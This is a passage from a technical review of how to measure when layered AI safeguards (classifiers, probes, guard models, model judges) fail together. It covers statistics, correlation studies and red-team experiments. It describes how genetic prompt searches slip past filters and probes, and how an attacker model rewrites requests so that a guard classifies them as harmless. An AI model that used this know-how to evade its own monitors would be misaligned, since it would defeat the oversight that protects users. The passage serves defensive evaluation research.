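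Two problems can make the resulting intervals too narrow. If the developer trains the machine labeller on the same human labels used to correct it, the correction looks more precise than it is. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only about 58% of the time when 10% of items had human labels, and 84% when 20% did. Cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to train and correct the labeller, largely solves this. The second problem is specific to rare events and occurs when the human sample contains no joint misses. The refined method then sets λ to zero and gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero.

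Li and colleagues avoid the second problem by building the correction into their betting method. They require every true failure to have some chance of a human check, because otherwise machine labeling could miss the same kind of failure indefinitely. They tested the method on recorded coding-agent sessions, aiming to bring the probability of an unseen kind of failure below 10%. Using corrected machine labels reduced the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896 on average, but raised the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. This is a good trade if reviewers cost much more than sessions. However, 10% is far above the rates that matter for joint misses.

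### Requests that come in clusters

One person may send 50 versions of the same harmful request, and if one gets through, others probably will too. Labelling all 50 then provides much less information than labelling requests from 50 people. If a developer samples whole accounts or conversations and labels $m$ requests from each, the variance is larger than for a simple sample of the same total size by the *design effect*:

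$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the correlation between requests in the same cluster. For rare events, it is roughly the chance that another request from an account is a joint miss, given that one is. Suppose the 300,000 labels cover 30,000 accounts with 10 requests each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the sample is equivalent to about 107,000 independent requests. If it contains no joint misses, the upper limit is about 280 in ten million, compared with 100 if the requests were independent. If ρ is 1, the sample is equivalent to only 30,000 independent requests, and the limit rises to about 1,000 in ten million.

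A developer can't estimate ρ from a sample without joint misses, so they have to take it from past incidents or assume the worst case, in which each account counts as one observation.

When accounts differ in size, the average number of requests per account understates the effect of clustering. If 99,000 accounts have one sampled request each and one account has 1,000, the average is about 1.01. But the $m$ in the formula is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of requests, which is about 11, so a single automated account can determine the precision of the whole estimate.

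Sampling individual requests at random avoids this problem for that month, because the sample represents the month's requests however they cluster. Clustering still matters for predictions. Suppose all 10 joint misses came from one person who found a wording that worked. Labelling all ten million requests would give an exact count for the month, but only one independent event for forecasting the next. For one event, the table of exact intervals gives a range of 0.03 to 5.6 such people per month. Grouping requests by account doesn't link people who copy the same prompt from one another, so the developer should also group requests by similar wording.

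### Extrapolating from near misses

If joint misses are too rare to observe, the developer can study events that come close and extend the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for single models. They start from the fact that a model gives different answers to the same query. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be positive even if the first answer was safe. They convert it to a score:

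$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1% and one in 1,000 has one above 10%, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will be above 32% and one in 100,000 above 56%.

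They tested this on machine-written queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the most dangerous query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates and depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. They also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

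Newer methods measure the elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated querying, and they used the results to forecast harm on unseen queries. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model's output probabilities, then go further in the same direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They also try reweighting, which is accurate when all failures take one form but can be badly wrong when the altered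 model doesn't reproduce some failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, the few examples get enormous weights. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent itself so that forecasts of its worst cases become more accurate.

All this work concerns one model's behaviour. A developer could apply the method of Jones and colleagues to a stack by running each request many times and recording how often all the layers miss it at once. But an input classifier usually gives the same verdict every time, so any request it blocks has a joint failure probability of zero, even if the request's score barely crossed the blocking threshold. The developer would need the classifier's raw scores to identify these near misses.

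Forecasting each layer separately doesn't give the joint rate. Suppose each layer gives harmful requests a suspicion score, and a fifth of the requests in the lowest-scoring tenth for layer A are also in the lowest-scoring tenth for layer B. So 2% of harmful requests are in both groups, twice as many as under independence. Each layer misses only the lowest 0.1%, and the developer has too few requests there to count joint misses. The forecast then depends on how the overlap changes further into the tail:

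| Assumption about the scores | Overlap in the lowest 10% | Joint misses per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1 |
| Jointly normal, correlation about 0.27 | 2% | about 12 |
| A fifth always overlap | 2% | 200 |

The last two assumptions fit the observed overlap equally well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of about 17. If scores are normally distributed, extreme values become less and less likely to coincide, whereas a constant overlap would fit if some requests use a trick that defeats both layers. Any forecast of a joint tail needs such an assumption, and common requests provide little evidence for choosing one.

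The developer can combine the layers' scores into one number, so that only one tail needs a forecast. For each harmful request, the developer subtracts each layer's threshold from its score and keeps the larger result. Both layers miss the request when this number is below zero. The developer can then count requests with small positive values and extend the trend below zero. This method hides the assumption about overlap but still relies on it, because the overlap between the layers must keep changing in the same way below the thresholds.

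### When the prior dominates

Bayesian estimation combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution describing which rates seemed plausible beforehand. For a rate, the usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $x$ joint misses in $n$ requests, the average estimate is

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

If $x$ is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. For the simple sample of 300,000 with no joint misses, four priors give these results:

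| Prior ($a$, $b$) | Joint misses expected beforehand, per ten million | Estimate after the sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 million | 17 | 64 |
| 1, 1 | 5 million | 33 | 100 |
| 1, 100,000 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 1, 10 million | 1 | 0.97 | 2.9 |

The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, but their estimates differ by a factor of two, even though the only evidence about the stack is the same clean sample. The second prior reproduces the rule of three. Williams and colleagues use the first, known as the Jeffreys prior, to avoid dividing by zero when they compare predicted and actual rates, so a behaviour with no cases in 100,000 conversations counts as half a case.

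A developer might choose the last prior after multiplying the layers' separate miss rates and trusting the result. This prior has the same weight as ten million observations, so 300,000 clean labels lower the estimate by only 3%. Its upper limit of 2.9 is well below the true number, 10, and the developer could not tell this from the sample. Finding one joint miss would only double the estimate, to about 2.

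A prior can be worth using if it comes from relevant measurements, such as an earlier month's joint misses in the same stack. The developer should report the upper limit both with and without the prior, so readers can see how much of the apparent safety comes from the current sample.

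## Joint failures measured without an adaptive attacker

Researchers can avoid the problem of rare events by testing layers on collections where harmful cases are common and already labelled. In the most detailed test of this kind, from October 2026, Yang ran one rule layer and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as shell commands and database changes. The correct verdict is "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180, and Yang counted misses only on the 560. According to the records, three of the judges were Claude models and the fourth was GPT-5.5. Each judge saw the text of the action without the human-written description, which often named the threat. Nobody rewrote an action in response to a verdict.

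### Rules with judges, and judges with judges

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%, counting referrals to a human as stops. Both missed the same 7 actions (1.3%), close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 29 misses in common (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected under independence.

The other pairs followed the same pattern:

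| | Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | Two judges (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median phi, referrals as stops | 0.002 | 0.34 |
| Median phi, referrals as misses | 0.014 | 0.43 |
| Pairs with a statistically significant correlation | 0 | 6 |
| Equivalent layers, referrals as stops | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| Equivalent layers, referrals as misses | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

When referrals count as misses, the floors for the equivalent-layer counts are all below 1.2, so a second judge added well under half as much as an independent layer would have. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

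The contrast between judge pairs and rule pairs held when the model versions changed. Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with each version fixed, and some judges' miss rates changed a great deal. But with referrals counted as misses, the judge pairs still came to between 1.20 and 1.37 layers, and the rule pairs to between 1.88 and 2.18.

### What a layer adds to the stack

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it would add to other layers. The rule layer would have added more to the three Claude judges than GPT-5.5, even though it missed 13.9% of the harmful actions on its own and GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, counting referrals as misses. Of the 32 harmful actions that all three judges let through, the rule layer would have caught 28 and GPT-5.5 would have caught 13.

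Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. He tested the layer against each of the four possible trios of judges. Depending on the trio, the layer caught 17 to 28 actions that the judges had missed, and it caught the same ones with or without the pack. In the cloud test set, the pack caught up to 17 actions that the old rules had missed, but all four judges had already caught them all. Even the list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed most harmful actions, caught two or three that each trio had missed.

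This is one rule pack tested on a small number of newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that extra rules are generally redundant.

### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies reduced the overlap little or not at all in Yang's test of a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the harmful actions. When referrals are counted as misses, DeepSeek paired with each of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models together. The pair with GPT-5.5 was at the bottom of that range. DeepSeek paired with the rule layer was worth 1.83 layers.

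Other work on model judges agrees, although it concerns tasks unrelated to safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average phi between the judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this to an effective number of votes with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average phi:

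$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

This quantity describes how much averaging the verdicts reduces random error, which is different from the number of equivalent layers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the description is exact only if every judge's errors vary equally. A voting panel fails when most of its members are wrong, but a stack fails only when all of them are, so the more relevant result for a stack is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. By Yang's formula, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 layers.

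In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, with a phi of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. The panel was still worth only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, so ambiguous items don't explain the overlap either.

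*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat milder case: ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A shared origin therefore seems to increase the overlap in errors, though some overlap remains between models of different origin.

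The exact correlations shouldn't be applied to safeguards. Kohli's judges were wrong on roughly a third of the items in the main test, far more often than a useful safeguard misses harmful requests, and the same phi has very different consequences when misses are rare.

### How far the rule layer's independence goes

Yang concludes that he detected no correlation but did not establish independence. Before collecting the new verdicts, he decided to treat a pair as independent if the 90% interval for its odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. He tested the rule layer paired with each of four judges, and none of the pairs passed. The interval for the rule layer and GPT-5.5, which shared only two misses when referrals counted as stops, ran from 0.31 to 10. An odds ratio of 10 would make their joint miss rate more than four times the product of their separate rates. Three of the pairs had too few misses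 to pass even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1. When referrals counted as misses, one pair's interval fell inside the limits, but the result did not hold after a correction for testing four pairs.

The pooled figures may also make the rule layer look more independent of the judges than it is. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in the cloud set, where Yang's counts imply that no judge missed more than four, counting referrals as stops. All three Claude judges missed more than 10% of harmful actions overall, so most of their misses were in the other sets. As with mixed traffic, layers that do badly on different groups look less correlated in the pooled data than they are within each group. The pooled odds ratios for the rule pairs run from 0.72 to 2.19, but the Mantel–Haenszel ratios, which compare cases only within the same test set, run from 1.74 to 3.96. None of these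 differs significantly from 1. For judge pairs, the corresponding ratios are much higher, at about 7 to 43. Within any single test set, the rule pairs still scored higher than the judge pairs, but most of the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

An independent layer is also of limited use if it often fails. The rule layer's miss rate in the cloud set is 52.9%, so even if its misses there were unrelated to a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge missed.

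The rule layer's weakest result came from another team's collection of risky code snippets. On the 558 snippets that Yang could compare, counting referrals as misses, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The rule pairs were only 43% to 49% of the way from complete overlap to independence, and the judge pairs were 11% to 19%. The rule layer and the most accurate judge had a joint miss rate of about 53%, compared with about 47% under independence and 60% under complete overlap. When Yang compared only snippets of similar difficulty, he no longer detected a correlation in two of the three rule pairs, which suggests that much of the overlap came from snippets that were hard for every layer.

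### Shared difficulty or a shared weakness

If the judges miss the same actions only because those actions are hard for any layer, replacing one judge with another may do little good. A weakness specific to language models would be a stronger reason to add a different kind of layer. Yang tried to separate these two explanations by rating each action's difficulty by the number of layers outside the pair that missed it. With the other two judges as raters, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses when referrals counted as stops, and 62% when they counted as misses. Adding the rule layer as a rater reduced these shares to 32% and 48%. The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to what is hard for a judge, so including them makes the rating less informative. No set of raters is obviously correct, so the data don't show how much of the overlap comes from difficulty.

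Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. This need not contradict Yang, since items that are hard for people may not be hard for models, and Kohli's and Yang's percentages measure different things.

Yang expected two judges to both miss an action more often when it contained encoded or indirect commands. These joint misses were less common than for other actions, but he had only 65 actions with such commands, and no pair of judges both missed more than three of them.

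### Why authored test cases aren't production traffic

People or language models wrote these actions as tests, and the number of each kind was a design choice. One of the three test sets has exactly 50 cases in each of six categories. Yang's pooled rates weight each test set by its number of harmful cases, not by how often such actions occur in a live service. If most harmful actions in a service involved cloud accounts, the rule layer's overall miss rate could be much closer to 53% than to 13%.

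The cases are also probably clearer than real ones, because the cloud set leaves out actions whose labels were disputed. Each action appears alone, whereas a command in a live service may be harmful only because of earlier commands. Small changes in context can matter a lot. Counting referrals as stops, the DeepSeek judge's misses in the cloud set fell from five to zero when Yang showed it the human-written descriptions.

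The Claude judges were also probably too strict for a live service, because they raised false alarms on 1% to 5% of the actions that should have been allowed. Loosening them could change which misses they share.

Yang's results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of layer to combine than about the joint failure rate of a deployed stack. They also provide little evidence about an attacker who studies the layers, since someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

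### Antivirus engines on captured malware

Antivirus research offers evidence from real attacks. An antivirus engine decides whether to flag a file, and a computer can run several engines and block whatever any of them flags. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) used 1,599 malicious programs that a network of honeypots, decoy computers that imitate vulnerable ones and record what attackers send them, captured between February and August 2008. Each program had arrived by hijacking a decoy, so the researchers knew it was malicious without relying on any engine. Safeguard logs lack harmful cases identified independently of what the layers flagged. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many companies' engines, checked each program with 32 of them every day for up to 30 days.

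Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, discarded six antivirus engines that missed more than 10% of scans and examined every combination of the other 26. No single engine caught every malicious program on every day, but 80 of the 325 pairs and 52% of the trios did. No program got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 engines together would have caught everything.

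The gains are large, but the engines do not seem to have failed independently. Each of the 26 engines missed fewer than 10% of scans, so under independence a pair could jointly miss 0.1% only if each engine missed at least 1%. Ten engines missed that many, so at most 45 pairs should have had joint miss rates of 0.1% or more, but 131 did. A few hard programs could account for much of this, since each program counts up to 30 times, and two programs that neither engine ever detects are enough to push a pair above 0.1%.

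Such programs did exist. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) compared how hard each program was to detect for all 32 engines and for the ten best. The ten best almost never missed the easiest three quarters of the programs, but they missed the hardest ones at least half the time, much as the full set of engines did. This resembles the invented example of easy and hard requests from the mathematics of N-version programming, but these attacks were actually in circulation.

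Even a pair with no joint misses across the 1,599 programs could have a joint miss rate of up to 0.19%, by the rule of three. However, Gashi and colleagues estimated that 1,054 of the programs were probably self-altering variants from 81 families. If each family counts once, there are about 626 separate programs, and the limit rises to about 0.5%.

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the study in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), using 922 programs from August 2012 and keeping 35 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of trios caught everything, although the median engine missed only about 0.18% of roughly 20,000 scans. Two such engines would have about a 7% chance of sharing at least one miss if they failed independently.

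The drop from 25% to 12% doesn't necessarily mean that engines had become more alike, because the share of perfect pairs depends heavily on whether a collection includes one or two programs that are very hard to detect. At least one program in the 2012 collection got past 31 engines, which alone disqualified 465 of the 595 possible pairs. A joint miss rate for each pair would be more informative.

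Engines also stopped detecting some programs they had previously caught. In the 2008 data, one engine did so for 586 programs, perhaps because its maker had deleted old detection rules. A measured joint failure rate can similarly go out of date when a developer updates a classifier.

These numbers can't replace measurements of AI safeguards. The studies tested only the part of each product that looks for known malicious code, and VirusTotal shares the files it receives with all the vendors, which may help them catch the same programs. The studies included no harmless files, so they don't show how many false alarms the larger combinations of engines would raise. The malware spread automatically, without anyone adjusting it to get past a particular pair of engines.

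### Guardrails on real conversations

No published study appears to have run several guardrails on a random sample of real chat logs and reported how often all of them missed the same harmful conversation. *RealHarm* (2025) comes closest. It tested ten moderation systems on conversations drawn from real failures of deployed AI applications, and assessed each system's detections and false positives, which don't determine how often the systems fail together.

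The two measures aren't quite comparable either. In an unsafe conversation, a system got credit for flagging any message from the user or the AI agent. In a safe one, only flags on the agent's messages counted against it, because the user's messages could be problematic even when the agent answered safely. A system that flags every suspicious question could therefore do well on detection without being penalized for false alarms. And because the collection consists of failures that somebody noticed, a joint miss rate calculated from it would leave out harmful conversations that went unnoticed.

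## Joint failures measured under attack

The malware and agent actions in those tests stayed the same whatever the safeguards did. An attacker who sees a request blocked can change it and try again, so there is no fixed list of requests on which to count joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguished three quantities that a developer might mean by "failing together" and measured all three on a seven-layer stack.

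### Goals, prompts and whole stacks

| Quantity | How the test works | What counts as a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal overlap | The attacker works against each layer alone | Both attacks achieve the same harmful goal, perhaps with different prompts |
| Prompt overlap | Every layer judges the same finished prompts | Both layers let the same prompt through |
| End-to-end rate | The attacker works against the assembled stack | A prompt passes every layer and draws a harmful response |

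None of these measures can replace another. Suppose one layer blocks every message shorter than 100 words, and another blocks every message of 100 words or more. An attacker who faces either layer alone can achieve any goal by changing the message's length, so goal overlap is complete. But no message passes both layers, so the end-to-end rate is zero.

Prompt overlap can also underestimate how often layers fail together under attack. Suppose one layer blocks any message with a digit in it and another blocks any message with a capital letter. The prompts that get past the digit rule may all contain capitals, and those that get past the capitals rule may all contain digits, so no prompt gets past both layers. An attacker who faces both can still get through every time by writing in lower case without digits.

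Of the three, only prompt overlap fits the formula that links phi to the joint pass-through rate. Developers ultimately want to know the end-to-end rate, but it doesn't show which layers stop the attacks, and it holds for only one order of the layers.

### Seven layers and two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, while Llama-2 refuses much more often. The attacks used 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, which also includes a harmless counterpart for each.

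Two of the seven layers are filters that look for statistically unusual text, one using the wording's probability under a language model and the other using odd characters or words. Two are probes, one at an early stage of the protected model's processing and one at a middle stage. A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies both the prompt and the response. A refusal-priming prompt adds text that makes the protected model more likely to refuse. The last layer, a perturbation aggregator, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and refuses or complies based on the majority result.

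The main attack was a genetic search, a program that generates many fluent versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and recombines them. It typically tried 720 candidates for each goal. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole search three times against each layer, which makes 300 attempts per layer, and a grader then judged whether the final response was harmful. For Vicuna the results were:

| Layer | Undisguised requests blocked | Main attack's prompts blocked | Attack success |
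|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 0% | 73% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | | | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | | | 65% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% |

The middle probe would look effective in a test on incidental misuse, but it blocked none of the prompts from the search. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a cruder attack that adds the same odd string of characters to each request, but none of the fluent prompts. Only the guard model reduced attack success by much.

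### Correlation with no safeguards present

Goal overlap looks substantial among the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard, with phi ranging from 0.49 to 0.65. This may be because some goals are easy to achieve whichever layers are in place.

To find out how much of the correlation comes from this, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model three times and correlated the outcomes. The three comparisons gave phis of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, the highest by only 0.026. The typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.34 wide, so no pair clearly exceeds the control.

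The control is below 1 mainly because the search is random. When Alotaibi and Ahmed graded the same responses twice, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.93, so inconsistent grading explains only a small part of the difference.

Two layers that did nothing would produce a phi of roughly 0.62, because attacking each of them would amount to attacking the bare model twice. A phi near that value therefore doesn't mean that two layers are independent. Five of the six layers other than the guard barely changed attack success, so most of these pairs were close to doing nothing. The comparison could hardly have revealed a weakness shared by two particular mechanisms when neither had much effect on the attack.

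### How much difficulty explains

As a further control, Alotaibi and Ahmed used two methods to estimate directly how much of the correlation comes from some goals being easier than others.

We can estimate in two ways how much of the correlation between layers' failures comes from task difficulty. The first is to control for how often the attack achieved each goal against the undefended model. This lowers the average phi for the 15 pairs of layers from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the correlation. The second is to use the earlier model of task difficulty, which assumes that difficulty is the only link between layers. It predicts an average phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

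Neither percentage holds in general. By the first method, difficulty accounts for 34% of the correlation on Llama-2, and for 48% on Vicuna under a different kind of attack. Some of the remaining correlation may also come from difficulty rather than a shared weakness. The first method measures each goal's difficulty by how many of just three attacks succeed, giving a score from 0 to 3. Goals with the same score still differ in difficulty, and those differences contribute to the remaining correlation.

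### The same prompts for every layer

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from one run of each search, including the search against the undefended model, and had every layer judge all 800. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any prompt, so the outcome with either layer was whatever the bare model did. This gave the two layers a phi of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness.

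Running the undefended model on the same prompts exposes this. A layer whose outcomes match the undefended model's isn't protecting anything, and its phi with any other such layer will be close to 1:

| Layer | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Phi with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.00 |
| Early probe | 0 | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 0.94 |
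| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 |

In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one layer changes how the model generates its answer or blocks nearly everything. For these pairs, the phi between the two layers is within 0.04 of the smaller of their phis with the undefended model. A developer who has already compared each layer with the undefended model would therefore learn almost nothing more from the pair's phi.

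Ranking safeguards by block rate can also lead a developer to keep the wrong one. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its phi with the undefended model was 0.97 because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its phi was 0.52, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

These figures come from a single run. The prompts were tuned against one layer at a time or against none, so they don't show what an attacker facing several layers at once would have written.

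### Attacking the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six assembled stacks on Vicuna. They compared each result with a prediction, the share of goals on which the separate attacks on the stack's members had all succeeded.

| Stack | Attack success, assembled | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
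| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven layers | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

No pair did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer by about 7 percentage points, but the results of the separate attacks had implied a gain of more than 17. The stack also fell short of the prediction on Llama-2, where attacks on it succeeded 6.3% of the time rather than 1.3%. It did no better there than the refusal-priming prompt alone, against which attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time.

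Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to layers that interact once assembled. Chance in the search could produce much of it without any interaction. The prediction counts a goal only if every separate search achieves it, so one unlucky search is enough to remove a goal that the attacker could usually achieve. Two searches against the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate and a phi of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on

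$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

of the goals. Two layers that did nothing would therefore give a prediction of 67% and an assembled result of 74%, much like three of the four pairs in the table. With six searches there are more chances for one to fail, so the prediction would fall further. The gap is a good reason not to calculate a stack's joint failure rate from separate attacks, but it is weak evidence that the layers interfere with one another.

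Interaction between layers is much clearer on harmless prompts, where results don't depend on the luck of an attack search. On 60 of the 100 harmless counterparts, at least one of the seven layers led to a refusal when tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer alone had caused the model to refuse. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, and the probes then read the altered activations. These prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, and the undefended model refused 8 of them, so the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. Even so, a developer can't predict a stack's false alarms by adding up those of its layers.

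### Layers that almost never fail

The six pairs that include the guard model have phis between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values don't show that the layers fail almost independently. The guard fails on 3% of goals and the likelihood filter on 72%, and two layers with those failure rates can't have a phi above about 0.11. Their phi is at that maximum, so the filter stopped nothing that the guard missed.

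With so few failures, the result for one goal can change the sign of phi, so a developer could not use it to choose between layers. Suppose attacks on the guard succeed on 3 goals out of 100, and attacks on another layer succeed on 74. If the 74 include all three of the guard's failures, phi is 0.10, the highest value these rates allow. If they include only two, phi is −0.03.

The problem gets worse as safeguards improve. On Llama-2, attacks on the guard succeeded about 1% of the time, and comparisons between repeated runs gave phis of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. If a layer never fails in the data, phi is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis works only where safeguards are weak, and they leave the problem unsolved.

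Even the control was unreliable on Llama-2, because the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 goals. The three comparisons between runs gave phis of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and no pair of layers exceeded it, which would have seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. A developer planning such a study can easily check whether it will be informative by first testing whether the attack succeeds often enough on the undefended model.

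None of the 300 attacks on the full seven-layer stack succeeded on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed report finding no successful attack within the search budget, and don't claim a success rate of zero. The rule of three wouldn't help much here, since it would put an upper bound only on the success rate of this search.

### A different attacker, a different weak layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the measurement using a language model as the attacker, which reads the protected model's reply and rewrites its own prompt. It tried about 24 candidates per goal instead of 720. As expected with the smaller budget, its success rate against the undefended Vicuna was only 22%, compared with 74% for the genetic search. The result for pairs was similar to the earlier one. The control was 0.30, and only one pair exceeded it, by 0.03.

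The finding about the guard model did not hold across both attacks. The genetic search got past the guard on 3% of attempts, while the language model did so on 19% with a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search recombines stock phrases, which the guard flags as an attack, whereas the language model rewrites the request so that the guard classifies it as harmless.

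They add that the guard is still useful, because 81% of the second attacker's attempts fail against it. But 78% fail with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have contributed little. This comparison may slightly understate the guard's contribution, since searches against a layer start from prompts that already work on the bare model and so get extra effort. An attacker who used both methods would have beaten the guard on at least 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%.

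This also matters for the assembled stack. Its 2.3% came from the genetic search and depended almost entirely on the guard, since the other six layers together let through 57%. A developer who tested only with that search would get good figures for a stack with one effective layer, and those figures would depend on the choice of attacker.

A guard can be less accurate on new prompts even without a new attack method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly but only 33.8% of the new prompts, which were not from public datasets. Guards may memorise patterns from public benchmarks during training. If two guards have learned from the same benchmarks, a test on public prompts could make both look strong and fail to reveal the new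 prompts that both miss.

### An earlier version with different results

Yang cites correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, and he took his threshold of 0.30 from the bottom of that range. He also notes that his pairs of judges have similar correlations. That similarity means little, because his judges assessed the same actions, while the earlier figures measure goal overlap between separate attacks.

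Alotaibi and Ahmed also report in the current version that the earlier figures are flawed because searches against different layers used the same sequence of random numbers. If neither of two layers blocked anything or changed what the search was aiming for, both searches went through the same steps and ended with the same prompts. Their outcomes differed only where the grader was inconsistent, so phi reflected the shared random numbers. The current version gives every search its own random seed and adds the comparison with the undefended model.

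The result for the assembled stack has reversed. In the earlier version, attacking the layers separately gave a predicted success rate of 19% against the six layers without the guard, but direct attacks on the stack never succeeded. The search found no prompt that passed all the input checks. The current version reports a 57.3% success rate. Its search starts from prompts that already work on the bare model and keeps working with blocked candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that discarding those candidates would understate what an attacker can do. The token-anomaly filter was also much stricter in the earlier version, which set its threshold on the same harmless prompts used for testing. Any of these changes could have contributed to the higher rate. A success rate of zero is therefore little evidence that a stack is secure when the attack may have been weak.

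The current results are also narrow in scope. Both models are small and date from 2023, every attack is a single message, and each of the two attackers follows one fixed method. The study provides no direct evidence about long conversations, agents or the commercial safeguard stacks that protect much more capable models.

### Per attempt, goal, participant or hour

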